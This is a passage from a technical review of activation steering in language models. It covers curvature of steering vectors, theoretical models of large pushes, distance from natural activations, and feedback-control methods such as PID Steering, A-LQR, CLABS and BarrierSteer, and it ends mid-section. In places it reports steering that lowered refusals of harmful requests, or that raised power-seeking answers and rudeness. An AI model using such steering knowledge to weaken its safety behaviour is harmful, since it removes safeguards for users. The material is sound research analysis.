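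For an activation with 4,096 numbers, the matrix has almost 17 million entries, too many to compute one by one. Azizi and colleagues instead estimate the product of the matrix and a chosen direction u. They calculate the gradient of the loss at two points, one with the steering vector shifted slightly along u and one with it shifted slightly against u. The difference between the two gradients, divided by the distance between the two points, approximates the matrix times u. The Lanczos method uses 40 such products to estimate 40 eigenvalues and their eigenvectors. With 12 prompts, this takes about 40 seconds per layer on one graphics processor. The 15 estimated eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the sharp subspace.

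They did this for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with four behaviours and three layers per model, giving 36 conditions. The condition number, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, ranged from 50 to 3,727. Two pushes of the same length can therefore differ enormously in their second-order effect, so limiting length alone controls curvature poorly. The exact condition numbers are less reliable than this conclusion, because longer Lanczos runs find smaller eigenvalues. In one condition, the value rose from 766 with 20 steps to 1,488 with 80. The estimated share of the steering vector in the sharp subspace was much more stable, at 4.61% with the standard 40 steps and 4.78% with 60 or more.

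### Two propositions about sharp directions

The first proposition splits the steering Hessian into two parts:

H = α² × average over inputs of (JᵀCJ + B)

The first part, JᵀCJ, is called the Gauss–Newton term and is the matrix F from the formula for the KL divergence. It is large in directions where a small push changes the model's predictions a lot. The second part, B, contains the curvature of the later layers. If those layers were linear, B would be zero and JᵀCJ would remain, so a direction can be sharp even where the logits respond in exact proportion to the push. Azizi and colleagues say that the first part usually dominates. If so, sharp directions are mainly those where a push changes the output most, rather than those where the network is least linear.

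This equation holds at any strength, but Azizi and colleagues use values from α = 1. They argue that the ratios between eigenvalues do not depend on α, because α² multiplies the whole matrix. The ratios stay the same only if J, C and B do. All three are computed at the steered activation, which moves as α changes, so they are less likely to stay the same as the push gets larger.

The second proposition concerns a correction that Azizi and colleagues call sharp removal. They subtract from the steering vector the part that lies in the sharp subspace. Let ε be that part's share of the vector's squared length, which was between 1% and 5%. The proposition makes three statements:

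1. The cosine between the old and new vectors is √(1 − ε), and the length shrinks by the same factor. For ε = 0.05, the cosine is 0.975 and the vector loses about 2.5% of its length.
2. To second order, the loss changes by at most s√ε‖v‖ + ½|λ₁|ε‖v‖². Here ‖v‖ is the length of the vector, s is the length of the gradient's part in the sharp subspace, and λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue.
3. The curvature along the new vector is at most |λ₁₆|, the largest eigenvalue left after removing 15 directions.

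The first statement follows from geometry alone and holds at any strength. The second and third apply only at α = 1 and for the first generated token. In the 36 conditions, λ₁ was 1.7 to 12.3 times λ₁₆, with a median of 4.0. Azizi and colleagues present this ratio as the reduction in curvature, but the proposition does not guarantee a fourfold reduction. The ratio compares two upper limits, and the curvature along the original vector could reach λ₁ only if the whole vector pointed along the sharpest direction. With ε = 0.05 and a ratio of 4, that curvature can be at most 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 = 1.15 times |λ₁₆|.

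### Steering along sharp directions and removing them

The experiments cover a wider range of strengths than the propositions.

| Result | Steering strength | Output measured |
|---|---|---|
| Condition numbers and the bounds on loss and curvature | α = 1 | First generated token |
| Reversal along sharp directions | Average over ten values from 0.25 to 5 | First generated token |
| Better answers after sharp removal | α = 3 or 5 | Answers of 80 to 150 tokens |

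Azizi and colleagues tested the sharp directions by rescaling the sharp part of each steering vector and steering with it alone. In all 36 conditions, this reversed the intended behaviour on 53% to 100% of inputs. Curvature alone can't explain the reversal, because the second derivative along a direction is the same for a push and its opposite. Azizi and colleagues suggest that sharp directions pick up wording and format, which can happen to accompany the opposite behaviour in the examples used to build the vector. This is plausible, but neither proposition proves it.

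The reversal rates also need a baseline. Azizi and colleagues count an input as reversed if the steered model gives the target token a lower probability than a token for the opposite behaviour, even if the unsteered model already preferred the wrong token. Random directions had reversal rates of 60% to 86% in most conditions. The sharp directions scored 86% or lower in 19 of the 36 conditions, so they may not have reversed more inputs than random directions there. The evidence is much stronger in the other 17, which include every refusal condition in Qwen and Llama, where the rates were 97% to 100%.

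Sharp removal has better support, although no proof covers it at the strengths used. Azizi and colleagues tested 25 conditions with 50 answers each, and the corrected vector scored better than the original in every condition. The largest gains were in refusing harmful requests at α = 5. Qwen refused 78% of them without steering. The original vector was supposed to increase refusals but lowered them to between 36% and 44%, while the corrected one raised them to between 88% and 98%. At one layer in Qwen, reversing the sign of the original vector raised refusals from 44% to only 68%, while sharp removal raised them to 98%.

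The gains were weaker for sycophancy. In a repeat with 200 answers per condition, sharp removal raised the honesty score by 0.011 to 0.089. At one layer in Llama, the best version of the correction only returned the score to the unsteered model's level, so it repaired the damage from steering but added no benefit. Removing 25 directions there instead of 5 gave a worse result than no correction.

The corrected vector also increased refusals of harmless requests. At α = 1, Qwen refused 4% of these requests without steering, 16% with the original vector and 11% with the corrected one.

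*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* attributes unreliable steering mainly to training pairs whose differences point in inconsistent directions. Steering had a larger effect, and moved fewer inputs the wrong way, when the individual differences agreed more closely with their average. This explanation and curvature could both be right, since averaging inconsistent pairs could leave a sharp component in the vector. Azizi and colleagues built each vector from only 20 pairs, while Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds, so the vectors from Azizi and colleagues may contain more noise than usual. Repeating their experiment with more pairs would show how much of the sharp component disappears without any correction.

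## Mathematical analysis and tests of large pushes

Derivatives at α = 0 describe small pushes, but useful steering is often too strong for them to be accurate. Some researchers study larger pushes by simplifying the model until they can calculate its output at every strength. Others keep the real model and study how far steering moves its activations from natural ones, because they suspect that this distance causes the damage from large pushes.

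### Why a word can become more likely and then less likely

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved how each token's probability changes with α in a simplified model. They divide the vocabulary into separate groups, one for each concept. Every text contains tokens from only one group, and a token is more likely to follow text from its own group than text from another. The model has one freely chosen vector for each text and turns it into logits with a single matrix, so no further layers follow the edit. They also assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its training data.

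Adding α times the steering vector then changes each token's logit at a constant rate as α grows. Up to a constant shared by all tokens, which drops out of the softmax, this rate is the token's average log-probability after texts that show the concept minus its average after texts that don't. A token becomes more likely as long as its rate is above the average rate of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Increasing α shifts probability toward the tokens with the highest rates, so this average rises and eventually exceeds the rate of every token except the one with the highest rate.

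Suppose three tokens start with logits of −2, 0 and 0, and these rise by 2, 1 and 0 per unit of α.

| α | Fast token (rate 2) | Middle token (rate 1) | Slow token (rate 0) | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 1.71 |

The middle token's probability peaks at α = 1, where the average rate equals the token's own rate. Its logit keeps rising after that, but the fast token's logit rises more quickly.

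The theorem covers any number of tokens. Each token's probability peaks at exactly one steering strength α, unless the token's rate is the highest or lowest of all. Tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower α than tokens inside it, so there can be a range of strengths where the unwanted tokens are already becoming less likely and the wanted ones are still becoming more likely. The peaks also depend on the input text, so no single α is best for every input.

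If the fast and middle tokens both belong to the target concept, their combined probability rises from 0.53 to 0.79, then 0.94, then 0.99. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that in their model the target concept's total probability always increases, following an S-shaped curve. A concept score can therefore keep improving while the model has fewer and fewer words left to express the concept.

### The loss, and the limit at very large strength

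They also worked out what steering does to the cross-entropy, which is the average loss on the training text. For small α,

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½α² × average variance of the rates

The variance measures how much the rates differ between tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and the average is over all texts. The formula has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss. A variance can't be negative, so a small push in any direction that changes the predictions makes them worse on average. This is the same quadratic law as the formula for KL divergence, with the coefficient now expressed in terms of the training data.

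In the example, the variance is 0.37. The formula predicts that the loss increases by 0.18 at α = 1, and the true increase is 0.20. At α = 10 it predicts 18.4, but the true increase is 11.3, because the loss eventually grows in proportion to α rather than α².

A real transformer behaves differently at such strengths because attention and the MLP take as input a rescaled copy of the activation, so the amount they add stays bounded however large α becomes. The term αv grows without limit and eventually outweighs everything else. The model rescales the total once more before computing the logits, which removes its length and leaves only the direction of v. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that if every token position receives a push, the logits approach those of the rescaled steering vector alone. The output then no longer depends on the prompt and the loss levels off, so a flat loss curve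 at high strength can mean that the prompt no longer affects the output.

### Tests on eleven models

Tests of these results covered 12 concepts, including joy, evil and medicine, and eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B. In every model, the loss on a million tokens of web text followed a U-shaped curve around a steering strength of α = 0 and levelled off at large strengths, as predicted.

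The evidence on individual tokens is narrower, because the researchers plotted only a few of the most likely tokens at α = 200. As α increased, the probabilities of most of these tokens rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. In the simplified model, the tokens with the highest rates should dominate at large strengths. This held when the researchers steered the final layer, but generally not at intermediate layers, where people usually steer.

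To measure the concept as a whole, they sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every strength and used Gemma 3 12B as a judge. Most of the curves were S-shaped. Most exceptions came from early layers, and in some cases punctuation marks became the most likely tokens. One curve for evil rose, dipped and rose again because the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter judging prompt removed most of the first rise. The judge also accepted any related word, even in text that made no sense, so a high score does not show that the answers were still usable.

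Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a two-step procedure from this. The user first finds the steering strength at which the output collapses onto a few tokens or no longer depends on the prompt. The user then searches below that strength for the strongest effect that keeps the loss of quality within a set limit.

### The validity-decay model

Nothing in this theorem refers to natural activations, but the formula of Xu and colleagues depends on them. They picture natural activations as a thin, possibly curved set, with decoding less reliable farther from it. For positive α, they write this reliability as

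D(α) = (1 + (α − a)²/L)^(−p)

Here a is the strength at which the steered activation meets the natural set, and L and p determine how quickly reliability falls on either side. Negative strengths have their own three constants. The model then predicts two quantities:

log-odds of the target concept = (kα + c) × D(α) + b

log-odds of a usable answer = u × D(α) + w

With a = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, D is 0.8 at α = 1, 0.5 at α = 2 and 0.2 at α = 4. If k = 1 and the constants c and b are zero, the log-odds of the concept are 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8 at these strengths, so steering beyond α = 2 weakens the concept. If w is also zero, the log-odds of a usable answer have fallen by half by α = 2.

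The close fits that Xu and colleagues report for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B are weaker evidence than they look. The formula for the concept has nine adjustable constants, counting both signs of α, and a smooth curve with that many constants can fit many shapes. Rescaling alone makes the logits level off at large α, which could also explain the flat ends of the curves. A stronger test would predict D from measured distances.

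### Angle and length

A push changes both the direction and the length of an activation. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* separates these two effects in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One method rotates the activation toward the steering vector without changing its length. Another adds the steering vector, with α chosen separately for each token so that the result points in the same direction as the rotated activation and differs only in length.

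An activation of length 40 at right angles to the steering vector can be brought to a cosine of 0.7 with that vector by rotation or addition. Rotation keeps its length at 40 and moves it a distance of about 30. Addition increases its length to 56 and moves it about 39.

Rotation had more effect than addition on the intended behaviour when the target cosine was small, but when it was large, rotation did much more damage to the model's predictions of ordinary text and preserved general knowledge less well. The researchers also tried rotating activations to a cosine of 0.7 and then rescaling them. In every split of the data, scaling them by 1.2 gave better predictions of ordinary text than keeping their original length.

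This counts against the idea that distance causes the damage, because the rotated activation keeps its natural length and stays closer to the original than the longer activation does. The researchers suggest that a longer activation can hold both the added concept and the rest of the context. The architecture may also contribute, because the next step in the model reads the same rescaled input in both cases and adds the same update, which changes the direction of a longer activation less.

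### Straight and curved paths

If natural activations form a curved set, a straight push between two of them can pass outside the set. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations at one layer for each correct answer. The averages for the seven days formed a ring, and they fitted a smooth curve through them. They then moved from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and replaced the model's activation with the point at each step.

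Along the curve, probability passed through the days in order, while along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours. In some tasks, unrelated words became more likely than any single answer near the middle of the line. The researchers also added up how far the output probabilities strayed from those the unsteered model produces. The total was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line for weekdays, and 5.21 and 13.49 for questions about people's ages. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the curved paths stayed on average 2.8 times closer to natural outputs than the straight ones.

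The comparison is well controlled because both paths have the same endpoints. But a straight line from Monday to Thursday also bypasses the activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, which may be why the model skips those days, rather than because its later layers handle unnatural activations badly. The jump may not matter to a user who only wants the answer to be Thursday. It matters more to someone who expects halving α to halve the change.

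Few behaviours have an order as clear as the days of the week. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) describes a way to learn the curved set from activations without labels. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies a curved method to broader behaviours, such as power-seeking. The method maps activations into a space that includes products of the original coordinates, takes a straight step there and maps the result back, which produces a curved path in the original space. On artificial data spread over part of a sphere, the straight and curved methods performed similarly when the curvature was low, but straight steps pushed the data far off the surface when the curvature was high.

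The results on language models were mixed. Raval and colleagues steered two models of up to 4 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the curved method had the larger effect in seven of eight comparisons. In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, it raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for the straight method. On open-ended answers, the curved method had the larger effect in three comparisons and the smaller effect in four, with one tie. It raised Llama's rudeness score by 26 points out of 100, while the straight method raised it by 86. These scores measure how strongly a trait appears, not whether the curved path preserved the model's other abilities.

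### Error-correcting basins

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) describes the natural set as a cluster of separate regions. The researchers rotated an activation through a full circle without changing its length, then ran the points on the circle through one or more later layers. On some parts of the circle, which they call basins, the layers drew neighbouring points together. On other parts, the layers spread neighbouring points apart, creating barriers between basins. Different natural activations usually lay in different basins.

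They also generated random activations with the same average and covariance as natural ones. Covariance measures how widely the numbers vary and how they vary together, so a distance based only on these two statistics barely separates the groups. But natural activations generally grew longer from one layer to the next, while random ones often shrank. At the best layers, this difference separated the two groups with scores of 0.965 to 0.997, where 0.5 is chance. After more layers, the random activations began to behave like natural ones, which suggests that the model partly corrects unnatural inputs.

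These basins resemble regions of attraction in control engineering. But the researchers measured them only along chosen directions and over a few layers, so the resulting maps don't formally guarantee the basins' extent.

Finlayson and colleagues argue that steering works by moving an activation across a barrier into another basin. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they moved only the first token of an answer into the basin for refusals, and the model refused to explain why the sky is blue. Their rule for choosing the steering strength α follows from this account. For each token, the rule searches along the steering direction for the point in another basin where the layers stretch the space least, and sets α to reach it.

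They tested the rule by steering Llama from English to Chinese. The table shows how often, across 10,000 tokens of web text, the most likely next token was Chinese or clearly not Chinese. The other predicted tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language.

| How α was chosen | Chinese | Not Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned fixed strength | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed strength tuned on Wikipedia | 74.8% | 8.2% |
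| Basin rule, separately for each token | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible strength for each token | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The rule's advantage over a tuned fixed strength was about 3 percentage points of Chinese tokens here, and only 1 point on Wikipedia text. The test measured one next token at a time, so it does not show whether longer answers made sense. The results still support the idea that where a push lands matters as well as how far it goes. An activation pushed onto a barrier may work worse than one pushed farther, into the next basin, so failures need not increase steadily with α.

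### What the vectors leave undetermined

The basin rule requires running later layers to find its strength. According to Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, the vectors alone do not contain enough information to predict the effect of steering on a given input. They assume that a model represents more concepts than an activation has dimensions, so the concept directions must overlap.

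For one input, the difference between an activation that expresses the target concept and the original activation defines the axis of an imaginary cylinder. Any steering vector has a part along this axis and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles can strengthen the target concept or competing ones, depending on where it points around the cylinder.

Gao and colleagues argue that one can predict the size of the sideways effect from the two vectors, but they prove that one can't reliably predict whether it helps or hinders, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same difference. Suppose three concepts have the two-dimensional directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A difference of (1, 1) could contain only the third concept or equal amounts of the first two, and the same sideways push may help in one case and hinder in the other.

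They tested the hypothesis with 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. When they shrank the sideways part of the steering vector, the concept appeared only at higher strengths, but the text also stayed coherent up to higher strengths. They also compared pairs of inputs to see whether those with similar axes needed similar strengths before the concept appeared. The correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero.

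A correlation near zero rules out only one simple predictor. The proof covers only predictions from the axis and the steering vector, so it doesn't rule out predictions that use the Jacobian or a trial run of the later layers, as in the basin rule. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found a link between consistent training pairs and reliable steering. The proof doesn't conflict with that finding, because the link concerns the average result on a dataset rather than the result for a single input.

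### Does distance from natural activations predict failure?

Raising α moves activations further from natural ones and also increases both the intended effect and the side effects. Failure would therefore increase with distance even if the distance itself did no harm.

Leaving the set of natural activations can't be enough to make a push fail. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, a 2026 paper, proves that steering almost always produces activations that no prompt could produce, whether the push works or fails. The distance from natural activations might still matter. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) measures it with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction. If they have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a push of length 5 counts as 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second. The method treats an activation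 as natural if its distance is below the 95th percentile of the distances in a reference set. This is easy to compute, but most of the random activations that Finlayson and colleagues generated would pass such a test.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts failures by their features. Across three families of concepts, 30% to 90% of failures occurred on prompts whose activations already pointed away from the steering direction. Another 10% to 35% looked the same as successes on every feature measured. Only 10% to 27% involved activations that were both far from the average and highly sensitive to small changes. A limit on distance might catch some of this last group but would miss many other failures. Even in this group, the distance could be a by-product of whatever made the activations unstable.

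Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether a push still works when it is no larger than a natural change. They gave a Qwen model and a Llama model ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. In a second version of each prompt, they shuffled the answers among the examples. The natural change that correct examples produce at a given layer is the difference between that layer's activations at the end of the two prompts.

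The steering vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. As a reference, the researchers replaced the final token's activation at the steered layer and every later layer with the activation from the correct prompt. At full length, the vectors achieved 54% of the reference effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama. Shrinking them to the natural length reduced this to 0.7% and 1.7%. Inserting the correct prompt's activation at only the steered layer also had almost no effect.

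Steering therefore succeeded in these two cases without recreating the state that the model reaches by itself. The ratios of 77 and 26 compare the push with the natural change in the activation, not with the activation's whole length, so they are not relative doses. Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there. The natural change may have been small because the models held most of the task information elsewhere, for example at earlier tokens.

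Small edits can work where a model uses the edited value. Shih and colleagues trained a model to track a hidden state through a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed the internal value of one written state without changing the visible text. The model applied the next move to the changed state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind.

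Isolating the effect of distance from natural activations would require an experiment that compares pushes at different distances but with the same relative dose and the same effect on the target behaviour. If the farther pushes damaged other abilities more, distance would be a cause of the damage, and limiting it would make sense. The closest existing comparisons give conflicting results. Following the natural curve made outputs more natural in the weekday task, but at large angles, activations stretched beyond their natural length preserved the model's abilities better than activations kept at that length.

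## Stability proofs for steering with feedback

Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every activation, including activations that already have the desired property. A closed-loop method measures each activation first and adjusts the steering accordingly. Control engineers can often prove that such a feedback loop settles near its target, and several research groups have tried to prove the same for language models.

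An early method, from Emily Cheng and Carmen Amo Alonso's *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees* (2024), keeps activations on the acceptable side of a flat boundary learned beforehand for attributes such as toxicity. If the boundary lies at 1 along some direction and an activation lies at 3, the shortest push to the boundary has length 2 and points back along that direction. A formula gives this push immediately, and the edited activation is guaranteed to meet the limit at that layer. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues note in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) that this guarantee is local and does not address stability over a long text.

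PID Steering, by Nguyen and colleagues, treats each layer as one step in time. A-LQR, from *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026), does the same. CLABS, from *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026), and BarrierSteer, from *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026), treat each generated token as a step.

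| Design | One step | What it measures | What the proof limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID Steering | A layer | The average gap between activations on wanted and unwanted examples | The same average gap |
| A-LQR | A layer | How far the current activation extends along a steering direction | The distance from a reference path through the layers |
| CLABS | A token | How far the activation at one layer extends along a steering direction | The gap between this measurement and its target |
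| BarrierSteer | A token | The score a trained safety classifier gives the activation | Departures from the region the classifier marks as safe |

### PID Steering

A proportional controller applies a correction in proportion to the current error. A heater controlled this way gives less heat as the room approaches the target temperature, and none when it gets there. But the room keeps losing heat, so it settles slightly below the target. Engineers remove this steady error by adding an integral term, which grows with the sum of past errors. They often also add a derivative term, which responds to the latest change in the error. A controller with all three terms is called a PID controller.

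Nguyen and colleagues define the error at each layer as the difference between the average activations on desired and undesired examples. This is the usual mean-difference steering vector, so adding a multiple of it at every layer is proportional control. They approximate the effect of one layer by

next error = A × (error − push) + w

If the push is K times the error, each layer multiplies the error by A(1 − K) and adds w, where A is the layer's average Jacobian and w is a disturbance that covers differences between examples. With single numbers A = 1.2, K = 0.5 and w = 0.1, each layer multiplies the error by 0.6 and adds 0.1, so the error settles at 0.25.

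Proportional steering is provably input-to-state stable for suitable values of the gain K, so the size of the disturbance limits the size of the remaining error. Under a mild condition, a disturbance that settles at a nonzero value also provably leaves a steady error proportional to that value.

An integral term can cancel the part of the disturbance that a push can counteract. The proof requires the size of A(1 − K) to stay far enough below 1 at every layer to leave room for the integral gain, so K has both a lower and an upper limit. If a layer can stretch the error threefold, K must lie between 2/3 and 4/3.

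In the example, an integral gain of 0.2 eventually removes the steady error but causes a large overshoot. Starting from 1, the error passes zero at the third step and reaches −0.62 at the fifth. The oscillation then shrinks by about 8% per layer, so roughly 6% would remain after 32 layers. Nguyen and colleagues prove that adding a derivative term does not increase the first overshoot. They also prove that some positive derivative gain keeps the loop stable, but the proof does not give its value.

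In these proofs, the error is averaged over the training examples, so it can shrink while the error on a particular prompt grows. Nguyen and colleagues compute the pushes in advance from those examples and apply the same pushes to every input. Skifstad and colleagues call the method effectively open-loop because it does not react to the prompt.

In the toxicity tests, adding the integral and derivative terms made less difference than steering itself. The unsteered Gemma 2 2B continued 4.17% of the test prompts with toxic text. A proportional method reduced this to 0.68%, and PID Steering to 0.51%. In Llama 3 8B, the three rates were 5.80%, 1.21% and 0.72%. The rates varied between runs by about as much as the two methods differed. PID Steering lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, by 1.8 points in Gemma and 0.8 in Llama.

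Skifstad and colleagues later compared both methods with their own and did not find the same advantage. In Gemma, 0.50% of continuations were toxic with the proportional method and 0.86% with PID Steering, while in Llama the two methods were almost equal. Neither helped in Qwen 2.5 14B, where toxicity was 3.64% and 3.52%, compared with 3.26% without steering. In these tests, the method proven to have a smaller internal error did not reliably improve behaviour.

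### A-LQR

A-LQR measures the activation of the prompt it is steering. It works as follows:

1. Compute the mean difference between desired and undesired examples at each layer. This gives a direction v and a length μ.
2. Set the target at each layer to λμ, where the user chooses λ. The activation should extend this far along v.
3. Compute each layer's Jacobian at the average activation of the desired examples.
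4. Use the Jacobians to calculate a gain matrix K for each layer.
5. While the model runs, measure how far the last token's activation extends along v, and add (target − measurement) × Kv.

If the target is 6 and the measurement is 2, the push is 4Kv, and there is no push once the measurement is 6. The gains K come from the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method that minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors and squared pushes over all layers. The gains are computed backward from the last layer so that each push allows for how later layers will change it.

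Recomputing the Jacobians for every token would be too slow, so A-LQR calculates K once and reuses it. This makes sense only if a layer's Jacobians are similar across inputs. Skifstad and colleagues compared 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma 2 2B, scoring their similarity from 0 to 1. The score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle layers, where it was around 0.5 for prompts on the same topic.

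This score is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares the directions of each Jacobian's largest outputs but not the input directions that cause them. Two matrices could respond to completely different inputs and still score 1 if their output directions match. Multiplying one matrix by ten would also leave the score unchanged. Tests of the whole controller are better evidence of whether fixed gains are safe to use.

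The main theorem limits how far the activation strays from a reference path, which consists of the average desired activations at successive layers. If d is the distance from this path at one layer, then

next distance ≤ c × d + e + ½L × d²

Here c is the largest factor by which the layer and its feedback can stretch a deviation, and e is the mismatch that arises because averages of real activations do not exactly follow the model's equations. The last term accounts for the error in the linear approximation, whose remainder constant is L. The theorem adds these contributions over all layers.

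With c = 0.5, e = 0 and L = 0.4, a distance of 1 falls to at most 0.70, then 0.45, then 0.26. For a starting distance of 3, the upper bound rises to 3.3 and then 3.8, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a return. The guarantee holds only for starting distances below 2.5. This threshold depends on L and resembles the edge of an estimated region of attraction.

Skifstad and colleagues estimated L from sampled prompts rather than deriving it from the model's weights. They ran the controller on each prompt, calculated the value of L that the run implied, and took the largest. The bound based on this estimate held at every layer in ten test runs on Gemma 2 2B. Even if those runs were independent of the samples used to set L, ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. The bound became looser on adversarial prompts and on Japanese inputs steered toward a path for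 computer code, although tracking stayed stable.

The theorem also assumes a controller that responds to the activation's whole deviation from the reference path. The version of A-LQR that Skifstad and colleagues tested for toxicity and truthfulness responds only to the activation's extent along v. A corollary covers this quantity, but it still assumes a controller that responds to the whole deviation, and it assumes that the reference path already meets the target. The proof therefore applies to a method closely related to the one tested.

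The table shows results without and with A-LQR. The truthfulness score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones.

| Model | Toxic continuations | MMLU under toxicity steering | Truthfulness score | MMLU under truthfulness steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.2% → 0.2% | 54.5% → 53.6% | 48.6% → 67.8% | 51.9% → 48.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.1% → 0.1% | 66.0% → 67.1% | 46.2% → 63.6% | 64.7% → 65.0% |
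| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.3% → 0.1% | 79.4% → 78.5% | 53.2% → 76.3% | 78.8% → 71.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 3.7% → 0.2% | 82.5% → 82.8% | 55.3% → 84.7% | 82.8% → 75.4% |

Toxicity steering lowered MMLU scores by at most one point in these models, but truthfulness steering lowered them by about seven points in the two largest. A 3-point limit on capability loss would rule out the truthfulness setting in three of the four models. The truthfulness gains may also be smaller on new questions, because the vectors came from the multiple-choice version of a benchmark and the test used the same questions in open-ended form.

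MMLU captured only part of the damage. In Qwen 2.5 3B, toxicity steering lowered MMLU by only about one point but raised the text's perplexity from 9.0 to 22.4. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is according to another language model.

### CLABS

CLABS, short for Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering, decides at each token whether to steer at all. The strength is fixed, and the user sets a budget for the share of tokens that may receive a push. At one layer, CLABS measures how far the activation extends along the steering direction, in standard deviations from its usual value. The error is the target minus this measurement. CLABS steers the token with probability

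p = p₀ + κₚ × error + κᵢ × running average of errors

and cuts p off at 0 and 1. The running average gives the newest error a weight of β. With β = 0.2, it covers roughly the last five tokens, so a text that stays off target receives more pushes than one that strays for a single token. The constant p₀ keeps the share of steered tokens within the budget.

The proof assumes that steering has a linear effect from one token to the next:

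next measurement = φ × measurement + (1 − φ) × s₀ + g × m + noise

The number φ is the share of the measurement that carries over, and s₀ is the level without steering. Steering the token makes m equal to 1 and raises the next measurement by g. Otherwise m is 0. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that the loop is stable if a = φ − gκₚ is at least 0 and below 1, and if

gκᵢ < (2 − β)(1 + a)/β

If φ = 0.6, g = 0.5, κₚ = 0.4 and β = 0.2, then a = 0.4 and the right side is 1.8 × 1.4/0.2 = 12.6, so the loop is stable for κᵢ from 0 up to 25.2. Near that upper limit, the loop still reduces the average error, but slowly. At κᵢ = 25, the error would eventually change sign at every token and shrink by only 3% each time.

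A larger κᵢ reduces the steady error but never eliminates it, because old errors fade from the running average. With a target of 0.75, s₀ = 0 and p₀ = 0.2, the error settles at 0.29 for κᵢ = 0.2 and at 0.125 for κᵢ = 2.

The theorem applies only while p stays strictly between 0 and 1. At κᵢ = 25, a change of 0.04 in the running average moves p across that whole range, so most of the permitted gains are unusable. The experiments used κₚ = 1 and κᵢ = 0.2. With these gains, a change of one standard deviation in the measurement moves p by slightly more than 1. If the measurements followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, p could lie strictly between 0 and 1 for at most about 38% of tokens.

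The architecture gives another reason to doubt the linear equation. CLABS measures and edits activations at the same layer. An edit there affects only later layers, while the next token's measurement depends on that layer and earlier ones, so the edit can change that measurement only by changing which token the model picks. Many edits may have no effect on the measurement while a few have a large one, so g is at best an average.

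CLABS still selected tokens well in the experiments. Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B away from toxicity and toward fear or sadness, comparing several ways to allocate the same steering budget. With the smallest budgets, CLABS shifted behaviour two to three times as much as random selection. When it steered about half the tokens, CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of the full effect on emotions.

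CLABS also did less damage to the text. When Gemma followed ordinary instructions under toxicity steering, steering every token raised perplexity from 23.0 to 41.2. Steering a random half of the tokens raised it to 30.2, and steering the half selected by CLABS raised it to 23.9.

Most of the benefit of feedback came from the proportional term, which responds to the current token. In a test on Gemma with half the tokens steered, CLABS reduced toxicity by 0.12 without feedback, by 0.21 with the proportional term alone, and by 0.24 with both feedback terms.

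The theorem cannot explain the benefit of choosing which tokens to push. Choosing helps because the effect of a push varies, but the proof treats that effect, g, as a constant. Eshraghi and colleagues point out that if every push had the same effect, the choice of tokens would not affect average behaviour.

### BarrierSteer

BarrierSteer uses a barrier function to keep activations out of a forbidden region. Nobody can write down this region for a language model, so Tran and colleagues learn it. They train a small neural network to give each activation a score b, which should be zero or higher for safe activations and negative for unsafe ones. Their labels apply to whole responses, so every token of an unsafe response counts as unsafe, even a harmless opening word.

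The method treats the change in activation from one token to the next as movement. If the movement breaks the following condition, BarrierSteer replaces it with the closest movement that satisfies it:

rate of change of b ≥ −γb

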